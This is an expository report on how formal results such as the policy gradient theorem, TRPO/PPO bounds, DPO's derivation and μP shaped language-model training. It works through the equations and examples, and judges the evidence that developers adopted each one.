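# Theoretical results that changed how AI systems are trained or evaluated

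## Kinds of formal result and tests of influence

In AI research, a formal result is a theorem, an impossibility proof, a guarantee, or a law that researchers have fitted to data and written as an explicit formula. Such results can affect both training, where developers turn raw text and human judgments into a working model, and evaluation, where developers or outsiders measure what the model does. Some have supplied the quantity that a training run minimizes or the rule for scoring a test. Others have drawn wide attention without visibly changing how developers work. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how language models are built and a standard for what counts as influence.

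### How developers train and judge a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. This text is usually 1 to 20 trillion tokens long, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, added up over the whole text. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1/100.

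Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model behaves. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on examples of good responses. The next stage depends on where the reward comes from.

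The reward in reinforcement learning can come from human comparisons. In the sequence that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls canonical, a fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to shift the fine-tuned model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. In production, developers usually repeat it because they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

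The reward can also come from a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against a test suite. These verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming but don't help with creative writing or conversational manners, where, as Krishnamurthy points out, no absolute verifier exists. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers who work on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning entirely. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still gives the three-stage sequence with human comparisons as typical. Both descriptions can be right for different systems, and the difference matters because a theorem about human preferences has no bearing on a stage of training that doesn't use them.

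Developers test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. They report the results at release in a system card, along with the results of tests for dangerous behavior. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. They found that companies tend to publish their evaluations but say little about their methods, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

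### From preferences to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

People who compare two responses supply a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. Developers commonly bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r and makes the chance that people prefer A to B depend only on the difference:

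P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning. A lead of 2 raises that to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

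The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also rules out circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A has the highest reward and must usually beat C, whether or not real people choose that way. The size of the gap between two rewards depends entirely on how often one response beats the other because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, a bare comparison may not show how strongly the person felt. Bradley-Terry is an assumption about people, and theorems that start from it apply only to the extent that the assumption holds.

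### Measuring how far training has moved a model: KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces it as a function from the agent's internal state to an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reference policy is the model as it was before the current stage of post-training.

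Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = the sum, over all outcomes i, of P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, and training raises its probability of answering yes from 0.5, under the reference policy, to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The order matters, because the divergence of the reference from the trained policy is 0.51. The divergence also depends heavily on how rare an answer was under the reference policy. If the reference policy had said yes only 1% of the time, moving to 90% would produce a divergence of about 3.8, ten times as much.

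KL divergence enters post-training as a penalty. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that strays far from its starting point may find responses that score well and are bad. Developers therefore often train the policy to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(trained policy, reference policy)

where β is a number that they choose. Suppose that yes earns a reward of 1 and no earns 0. Moving from 50% to 90% yes raises the expected reward by 0.4. With β = 1 the penalty is 0.37, so the move is barely worth making, and going on to 99% would leave the total lower than at the start, since the reward gain of 0.49 comes with a penalty of 0.64. With β = 0.1 the penalty shrinks to 0.06, and 99% beats 90% comfortably. Krishnamurthy compares the penalty to an elastic band, and adds that in practice developers apply it token by token and do not compute the divergence over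 whole responses.

### Four kinds of formal result

Some theorems contain a procedure that developers can implement directly. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses an equation that links rewards to the best policy under the KL penalty, so developers can train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A guarantee limits what can go wrong as long as stated conditions hold. For example, it might ensure that no single person's data can change the probability of any output of the training process by more than a fixed factor. Guarantees typically fail by being true but uninformative. A proof that a model's error rate is below 200% is called a vacuous bound, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

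An impossibility proof shows that no method can meet all of a given set of conditions. Hallucination bounds are an example, since they show that a model with certain statistical properties must sometimes state falsehoods. Power-seeking theorems fit slightly awkwardly in this category because they prove a tendency rather than an impossibility: for many goals, it is optimal to keep one's options open. Researchers still cite them in much the same way, as warnings.

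Fitted laws are formulas derived from experiments, such as one in which the pretraining loss falls as a power of the number of parameters. Researchers train a series of models, fit a curve to the results and publish its equation. This report includes fitted laws because developers can use them as they would use a theorem, entering quantities they can choose, getting a prediction before spending the money, and checking it afterwards. The laws are unproved, though, and a mathematician might reasonably object to listing them with theorems. Including them also makes it possible to examine whether proof affects which theory gets used, which a comparison limited to proved results could not show.

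A theorem can be correct and still not apply to any real model, because its assumptions may not describe one. Fitted laws are based on measurements of real models, so the doubt is whether they hold outside the range measured. For example, a developer who extrapolates from small training runs to one a thousand times larger assumes that the fitted curve continues to hold at that scale.

### Three tests of influence

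One test of influence is whether use of the result is documented. A developer's technical report or released code can settle this. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the best-documented models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop it, lists its training stages and reports that generating data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training on verifiable rewards took about 4.9 million GPU-hours. Code can be more exact than prose. Textbooks present the KL penalty as the usual form of the objective, but the reinforcement-learning stage of nanochat, a small open-source training program by Andrej Karpathy, has no such penalty, as Krishnamurthy notes beside an excerpt from it. A statement that developers usually include a formula is therefore poor evidence about any one model.

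One test is whether practice would have been different without the result. The evidence is that developers changed what they did after the result appeared, and ideally that they gave it as their reason. The order of events alone proves little. Engineers often find a method by trial and error before a theorem explains it, and the theorem may then get credit for a practice it did not cause. This test is probably the hardest to pass with any certainty, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the result.

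Another test is whether anyone has measured an effect. The best evidence is an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without one component and compare the two. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things change in the meantime. For example, the transparency index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had also introduced 55 new indicators out of 100, made several old ones stricter and scored a different set of companies. Some of the fall is real, since the index team found companies that no longer disclose things they once did, but nobody knows how much.

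A result can pass one test and fail another. A loss function might appear in every published recipe but do no better than a simpler existing one. A developer might drop a plan because of a warning, which would leave no evidence in the code. A result is inert if it has no documented effect on how developers train or evaluate systems, however often people cite it.

### What citations and silence can show

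Citation counts are the easiest measure of influence to obtain, but they meet none of the three tests. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 authors from many fields how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their own papers. Respondents rated 54% of 17,154 references as having had minor or very minor influence, with the lowest grade meaning that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. An earlier literature review, *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), also concluded that most citations are not influential.

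The survey gives some support to citation counts as a measure of influence. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6% for a work with a single citation to 21% for a work with 10,000. That still leaves about four in five citations of a very famous work without major influence. Respondents were also reporting influence on their papers, not on how AI systems are trained. A theorem can redirect later theoretical work without changing a single training run, and training runs have no reference lists to show which results influenced them.

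It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a developer doesn't use a result because it hasn't said so. The transparency index has 34 indicators for what goes into a model, including the stages of training, the objective at each stage and the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of the 34 for models that were current in May 2025, while IBM met all of them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the companies that scored zero on a separate group of indicators about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

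Part of this silence is company policy. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described leading firms telling employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Xu Yue (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reported on a study of 317 private AI companies that had at some point been valued at over a billion dollars. More than half had never played a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, so it somewhat overstates how little they publish.

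"No documented use" is therefore a weaker finding than "no use", by an amount that depends on how much the developer publishes. If a method appears nowhere in the reports and code for Olmo 3, its developers very likely did not use it. The same absence from what OpenAI or Anthropic has published is little evidence either way. Secrecy also hides the evidence for the other two tests, since a laboratory that keeps its recipe private will seldom explain why it changed the recipe or publish the ablation. Claims about evaluation are somewhat better supported, because companies do publish scores and descriptions of their tests. Still, secrecy is no reason to infer that a laboratory must be privately using a theorem because the theorem is good. Calling a result inert describes only the public evidence at a given date, and a single technical report could change that assessment.

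## Theorems that became training objectives

Post-training needs an objective, a quantity that the training run raises or lowers step by step. Most objectives developers now use go back to a theorem: the policy gradient theorem, a bound on how far a policy can safely move in one step, or the equation behind DPO. Developers' code implements nearly all of the mathematics in some cases and very little in others.

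### The policy gradient theorem

Changing a policy changes what it does in each situation, and it also changes which situations the policy meets later. A developer who wants to raise the expected reward by gradient ascent, adjusting the parameters in the direction that raises it fastest, seems to need the derivative of both effects. The second depends on how the environment works, which the developer may not know. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the second derivative drops out:

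∇J = the sum, over states s, of d(s) × the sum, over actions a, of ∇π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

J is the expected total reward, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The weight d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, π(a|s) is its probability of taking action a there, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from then on. The formula contains no derivative of d(s), so a developer can estimate the gradient by running the policy and averaging over the states visited and actions taken.

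For a language model, one can treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. The theorem then reduces to

∇J = the average, over prompts and sampled responses, of r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)

Training raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. The resulting gradient estimate can be very noisy. If a reward model scores every response between 100 and 101, each update strongly raises the probability of whatever was sampled, including bad responses, and the difference between good and bad responses emerges only after a huge number of samples.

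The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the extra term averages to

b(x) × the sum, over responses y, of π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) × ∇(the sum of π(y|x)) = b(x) × ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities always add up to 1 and a constant has no gradient. Sutton and colleagues noted that the baseline affects none of their theorems but can substantially affect the variance of the gradient estimate. They suggested using the best available estimate of the reward expected from each state. Developers long followed that advice by training a second network, the critic, to make the estimate.

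Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. The model samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's mean reward is the baseline. Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO then divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek used GRPO for that model because it avoids the need for a critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself.

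GRPO departs from the theorem in two places. It includes the answer's own reward in the group mean, so the baseline depends slightly on the response. This shrinks the expected gradient, by 1.6% for a group of 64, but doesn't change its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a step the theorem gives no reason for. This matters more, because it gives some questions more weight than others. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.12 for one it gets right once in 64 tries, so the division multiplies the harder question's gradient by about four times as much.

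Some developers have since removed both departures. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model from JetBrains. They compare each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group and do not divide by the standard deviation. They also discard any group whose answers all earned the same reward, because every advantage in it would be zero, and sample about 1.5 times as many answers to make up for the discarded groups.

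DeepSeek and JetBrains both publish the formula they optimize, so the use of this mathematics is well documented. It is less clear whether practitioners needed the 1999 theorem. Sutton and colleagues credit an older algorithm, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, with an unbiased estimate of the same gradient, and REINFORCE is enough when the whole response counts as one action. Their paper added a justification for learned value functions, which they thought essential for rapid learning and which GRPO leaves out.

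The measured effect of GRPO is large, but the baseline may not account for all of it. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model trained with GRPO scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark, and it did better on every test than it had before GRPO. In a smaller experiment, GRPO also outperformed a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. However, the GRPO runs used a learned reward model while the other method used a rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

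### TRPO's bound and PPO's clipping

The gradient gives a direction but no safe distance. The samples come from the old policy, and they become a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that accounts for the distance:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × KLmax(old, new), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

L(new) estimates the new policy's reward using the states that the old policy visited. KLmax is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. An action's advantage is how much its expected reward exceeds the policy's average in a given state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

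If the new policy is the same as the old one, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore have a true reward above J(old). Maximizing the right-hand side at every step, with exact advantages, would never make the policy worse.

The trouble is that C can be very large. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 39,600. L(new) can then exceed J(old) by at most 100, while a divergence of only 0.02 brings a penalty of 792. The bound is vacuous for such a step, yet 0.02 is an ordinary divergence for one update of a simulated robot's policy. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty from their theory would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), instead sets a fixed limit on the divergence. It also replaces the largest divergence with the average one, which they called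 a heuristic approximation. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied a proof for this kind of limit, but it only caps how much worse a step can make the policy, which is weaker than guaranteeing steady improvement.

Two years after TRPO, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the explicit limit as well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works with the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It maximizes the average of

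min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take an action with an advantage of 1 and an old probability of 10%. Raising the probability to 12% increases this term from 1 to 1.2, and raising it to 15% adds nothing more. For a bad action, the gain stops once its probability has fallen by a fifth. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the whole penalty.

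The reasons for moving from TRPO to PPO were practical. TRPO has to solve a constrained optimization problem at every update, and it does not work with some common network designs, such as those where the policy and the critic share parameters. PPO requires changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program. Clipping also performed best in an ablation on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1. Clipping, which has no proof behind it, scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty, the form the theory suggests, scored 0.74. A version with neither scored −0.39, so some limit on the step was necessary. The networks in these tests had only two layers of 64 units, so the ranking may not carry over to language models.

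PPO does not inherit the guarantee, because its clipped objective is a lower bound on L, and L without the penalty term is not a lower bound on the true reward. *ExO-PPO* (2026), a paper on reusing old data in PPO, says that PPO clips the ratio and then ignores the second term of the bound. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio out of range, but the ratio can still leave the range because an update made for one token changes parameters that affect all the others.

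Language model training departs even further from the theorem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that value functions in preference tuning and reasoning training often use a discount factor of 1. That makes the denominator of C zero and the penalty infinite, so the bound in this form gives no information. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and the JetBrains team uses a clipping range that leaves more room to raise a probability than to lower it, an asymmetry the bound does not explain.

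The bound itself therefore appears in none of these training recipes, but DeepSeek's and JetBrains's both use the clipped ratio, which developed from it. This history is unusually well documented. TRPO began as an approximation to the proved procedure, and PPO began as an attempt to match TRPO's reliability with less computation. Engineers would probably have found some way to limit step sizes without a theorem, though perhaps not by limiting probability ratios. Researchers also still use the bound. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it to argue for a different way of controlling the ratio, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies it to training agents.

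### Deriving direct preference optimization

PPO-based RLHF trains a reward model, usually a critic too, and generates new responses throughout the run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can aim at the same optimum with one loss function and a fixed set of preference pairs. The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective given earlier, which for a policy π and a reference policy π_ref is

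expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Define a new policy by taking the reference policy and multiplying each response's probability by an exponential of its reward:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*)

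The first term does not depend on the policy being trained, and the penalty is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. In the earlier example, the model can only answer yes or no, starts with even odds, and receives a reward of 1 for yes. The best policy answers yes 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β = 0.1.

This solution was already known, but developers couldn't use it directly because Z(x) is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. The new step was to solve the equation for the reward:

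r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β × log Z(x), and it cancels in the difference that Bradley-Terry uses. The probability that people prefer response w to response l becomes

σ(β × log(π\*(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β × log(π\*(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)))

Every quantity in it is a probability that a language model can compute. The final step is to put the policy in training in place of π\* and make the observed choices as likely as possible. For each pair, with w now the response that people chose and l the one they rejected, the DPO loss is

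−log σ(β × log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β × log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)))

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the chosen response's log-ratio to +2, making it 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected response's to −1, making it 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.57, and the loss falls to about 0.55.

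Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, any reward function can be represented by some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The gradient of the loss gives most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly, which is useful because a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

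### The original experiments

In the first test, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, so the team could exactly plot reward against KL divergence. Over 22 training runs, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two methods share an objective, so the gap must come from how well each optimizes it.

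With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time when prompted only to pick the better summary, and 54% when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

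The dialogue results are harder to interpret. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and it needed far less computation. But the public PPO model used for comparison never did better than an untuned base model, so this experiment has no working PPO baseline. No model in the study had more than 6 billion parameters.

### Where the derivation stops holding

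The derivation assumes that training has found the optimum and that the data give people's true preference probabilities, but real datasets usually contain only one verdict per pair of responses. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that always wins has an infinitely higher reward, so the DPO loss for a single verdict keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows. A perfect fit would drive the rejected response's probability to zero whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty that was explicit in the original objective would no longer restrain the policy. Reward models can overfit in the same way, so developers commonly train them for only one pass through the data, but in ordinary RLHF a separate penalty still restrains the policy. The DPO loss also treats disagreement between people as noise around a single reward.

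Another problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair. In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a loss of 0.55. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same loss, although the preferred response is then only 5% as likely as it was under the reference policy. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has rated.

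Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes adding a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, partly to keep that probability from falling. This term does not come from DPO's derivation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO, already combined a ranking loss with a term of this kind.

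Developers also try to keep the pairs close to what the current model would write. Rafailov and colleagues recommended that anyone using a borrowed dataset first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference policy. Meta ran DPO in several rounds and relied mainly on the most recent preference data, which came from its best models of earlier rounds. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment that suggests why this helps, comparing two versions of a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version kept sampling answers from the model as it trained, while the other used only the starting model's answers. They did about equally well at first, but the version that kept sampling pulled clearly ahead later, once the model had changed. DPO in its original form also doesn't sample new answers during training, though the experiment did not test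 it.

Liu and colleagues sort the many variants of DPO by which part of the method each one changes, such as the data, the divergence that keeps the policy near the reference, or the tendency to favor long responses. So many variants indicate that DPO is widely used, at least among researchers, but they also suggest that the published loss was seldom sufficient without changes.

### DPO's place beside verifiable rewards

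Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 after trying PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Later in 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, then applies a form of DPO that corrects for response length, and then uses reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The institute kept those three stages for Olmo 3.

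Other developers leave DPO out. Kojic and colleagues go straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts covering code, mathematics, tool use and other skills. They say a program can check every answer, so they don't need to train a reward model whose errors might dominate the learning signal. But their checking system includes a language model that grades free-form responses, so some of the rewards are less verifiable than this suggests. They also omit the KL penalty, as do several recent open systems they cite. The equation from which DPO starts depends on that penalty, so it does not apply to their training run.

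*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents RLHF, DPO and verifiable rewards as parallel options, but developers can also combine them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) includes a web agent pipeline with a DPO stage, where the preferences come from the verdicts of automatic guardrails. In such a pipeline, DPO is a way to learn from any source of better and worse examples with little compute, and the Bradley-Terry account of human choice matters much less.

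The largest laboratories disclose too little for outsiders to put a percentage on DPO's share of post-training. The move toward verifiable rewards has probably reduced that share in work on mathematics, code and agents, but DPO remains an obvious choice for training qualities that a program can't check.

DPO is the best-documented use of a theorem in post-training, because developers train with the derived formula itself, though often with additions. The original experiments and Meta's comparison with PPO also measured its effects. It is less certain that practice would have been different without the theorem. SLiC-HF and RRHF, another method of the period, also trained models on ranked responses without reinforcement learning, and neither loss came from this derivation. Developers would likely have adopted some simple loss on preference pairs anyway. The theorem determined which one, and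 it gave them a reason to expect that DPO targeted the same policy as reinforcement learning while using less compute.

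## Rules for scaling up a training run

A laboratory that trains one model for months cannot repeat the run to look for better settings, so it has to choose the step size, the random starting values, the number of parameters and the amount of data from much smaller experiments. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for choosing the step size and starting values, which its inventors derived from theorems about infinitely wide networks. The compute-optimal scaling law, which guides the choice of parameter count and amount of data, is a curve fitted to experiments. Muon, a newer method of turning gradients into parameter changes, approximates the solution of a small optimization problem.

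### The infinite-width argument for μP

The width of a network is the number of units in each of its layers, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Both are hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose and training does not change. The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best learning rate for small image classifiers shifted about tenfold between width 256 and width 8,192. At the narrowest network's best learning rate, the widest network did very badly or failed to train.

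"Tensor Programs V" explains the remedy with a sum of random numbers. The sum of n independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 typically has a size of about √n. If a task goes best when a multiplier c brings that size to 2, the best c at n = 256 is 2/16, or 0.125. Using the same c at n = 8,192 would give a size of about 11. If c is written as α/√n and α is tuned instead, the best α is 2 at both values of n. μP applies this idea to every hyperparameter whose proper scale depends on width.

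The learning rate needs its own rule because training updates are not independent random numbers. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. Language model developers mostly use Adam, an optimizer that changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Because gradients depend on the inputs, the n weight changes tend to push the sum in the same direction and together change it by about n times the learning rate. With inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.004, one step changes the unit's output by about 1 at width 256 and by about 33 at width 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by 32, to 0.000125, brings the change at the larger width back to about 1.

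Other parts of the network need different treatment. The embedding, the layer that looks up a list of numbers for each token, does not sum over the width, so its learning rate stays the same. Going from width 256 to 8,192, the rules for Adam are:

| Part of the network | Variance of the starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by 32 | divided by 32 |
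| Output layer | divided by 1,024 | divided by 32 |

μP also changes attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. The usual formula divides each attention score by the square root of the vectors' length, which suits unrelated vectors. μP divides by the length itself, because training makes the vectors correlated.

An earlier paper in the same series had proved that a network set up this way approaches a limit as its width grows, and that every layer keeps learning in that limit. Under the standard setup, activations grow without bound as the network gets wider. If training behaves almost identically at every large width, the best learning rate should be almost identical too, so a developer can tune it on a narrower model and reuse it on a wider one.

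The theorem did not cover that last step, which was an inference. Soufiane Hayou has since proved that the best learning rate settles to a fixed value under μP, but only for networks without the nonlinear functions that real models use. Yang and colleagues also pointed out a puzzle in their own argument. The narrow model must be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, but if its loss also matched, the large model would be unnecessary. In practice, the best settings converge at much smaller widths than the loss does, and they leave the reason as an open question.

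### Measured gains and evidence of use

In the best-known test, Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a small model and copied them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They made the small model by shrinking the large one's width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model. With the copied settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well overall as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

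The paper reports flaws in this comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake. The μP model also kept diverging at the usual 16-bit precision, so the team trained it at 32 bits but lacked the resources to repeat the baseline that way. On one of the tasks, predicting the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples, the μP model scored 74.7% against 77.1% for the rerun.

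A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives cleaner evidence. The team compared tuning a 40-million-parameter model directly with tuning a quarter-width version and copying its settings to the full model using μP. Both methods had the same total compute, and each search was repeated 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with μP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

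Several developers of models with published recipes state that they use μP or a variant. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, cite reports on Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, among others. The evidence for the largest laboratories is weaker:

- Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP. Files that belong to a model are better evidence than a remark about it, though they don't show how xAI chose the values.
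- Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4. Its announcement described a way to set per-layer learning rates and starting scales that carry over between model sizes, which is what μP does, but Meta published no formula.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the μP paper, several of whose authors worked at OpenAI. A line in a reference list is not documentation of use, although the overlap in staff makes use plausible.

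Without the theorem, developers could still have trained large models well by finding the best learning rate at several small sizes, fitting a curve and extrapolating, as DeepSeek did for its first language model. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) note in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that such fits need searches that take a lot of computation, and that they may fail outside the range measured. So μP probably reduced both computation and risk for its users.

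### The dispute over why μP works

Yang and colleagues listed weight decay among the hyperparameters that μP does not transfer. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and many people think of it as a way to prevent overfitting. Kosson and colleagues concluded that weight decay produces much of the benefit credited to μP.

Their analysis concerns relative change, the size of an update as a fraction of what it updates. For one layer,

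relative change in the output = alignment ratio × relative change in the weights

The alignment ratio measures how strongly the latest weight update lines up with a layer's inputs, relative to how strongly the weights themselves do. μP's derivation assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of the width, so relative weight changes should be about 5.7 times smaller in a network 32 times as wide. When Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models, they found this pattern only briefly at the start. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths they compared, and from then on equal relative weight changes produced equal changes in output.

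The likely reason is that the theory assumes an infinitely wide network, while in practical training the number of examples in a batch exceeds the network's width. In these experiments, a batch held about a million tokens and the width was at most 6,144. Each update then mixes the effects of so many examples that it no longer lines up closely with any one of them.

Weight decay happens to correct for this. After enough steps, the weights shrink as much as they grow, and their relative change per step settles at a level proportional to √(learning rate × weight decay). By default, software shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. If a developer divides the learning rate by 32 and leaves the decay setting alone, relative changes end up 5.7 times smaller in the wide network, as μP prescribes, and the best learning rate transfers poorly.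 Independent weight decay instead multiplies the decay setting by 32, which keeps the product the same. μP's scaling then eventually cancels out, and the best learning rate transfers well.

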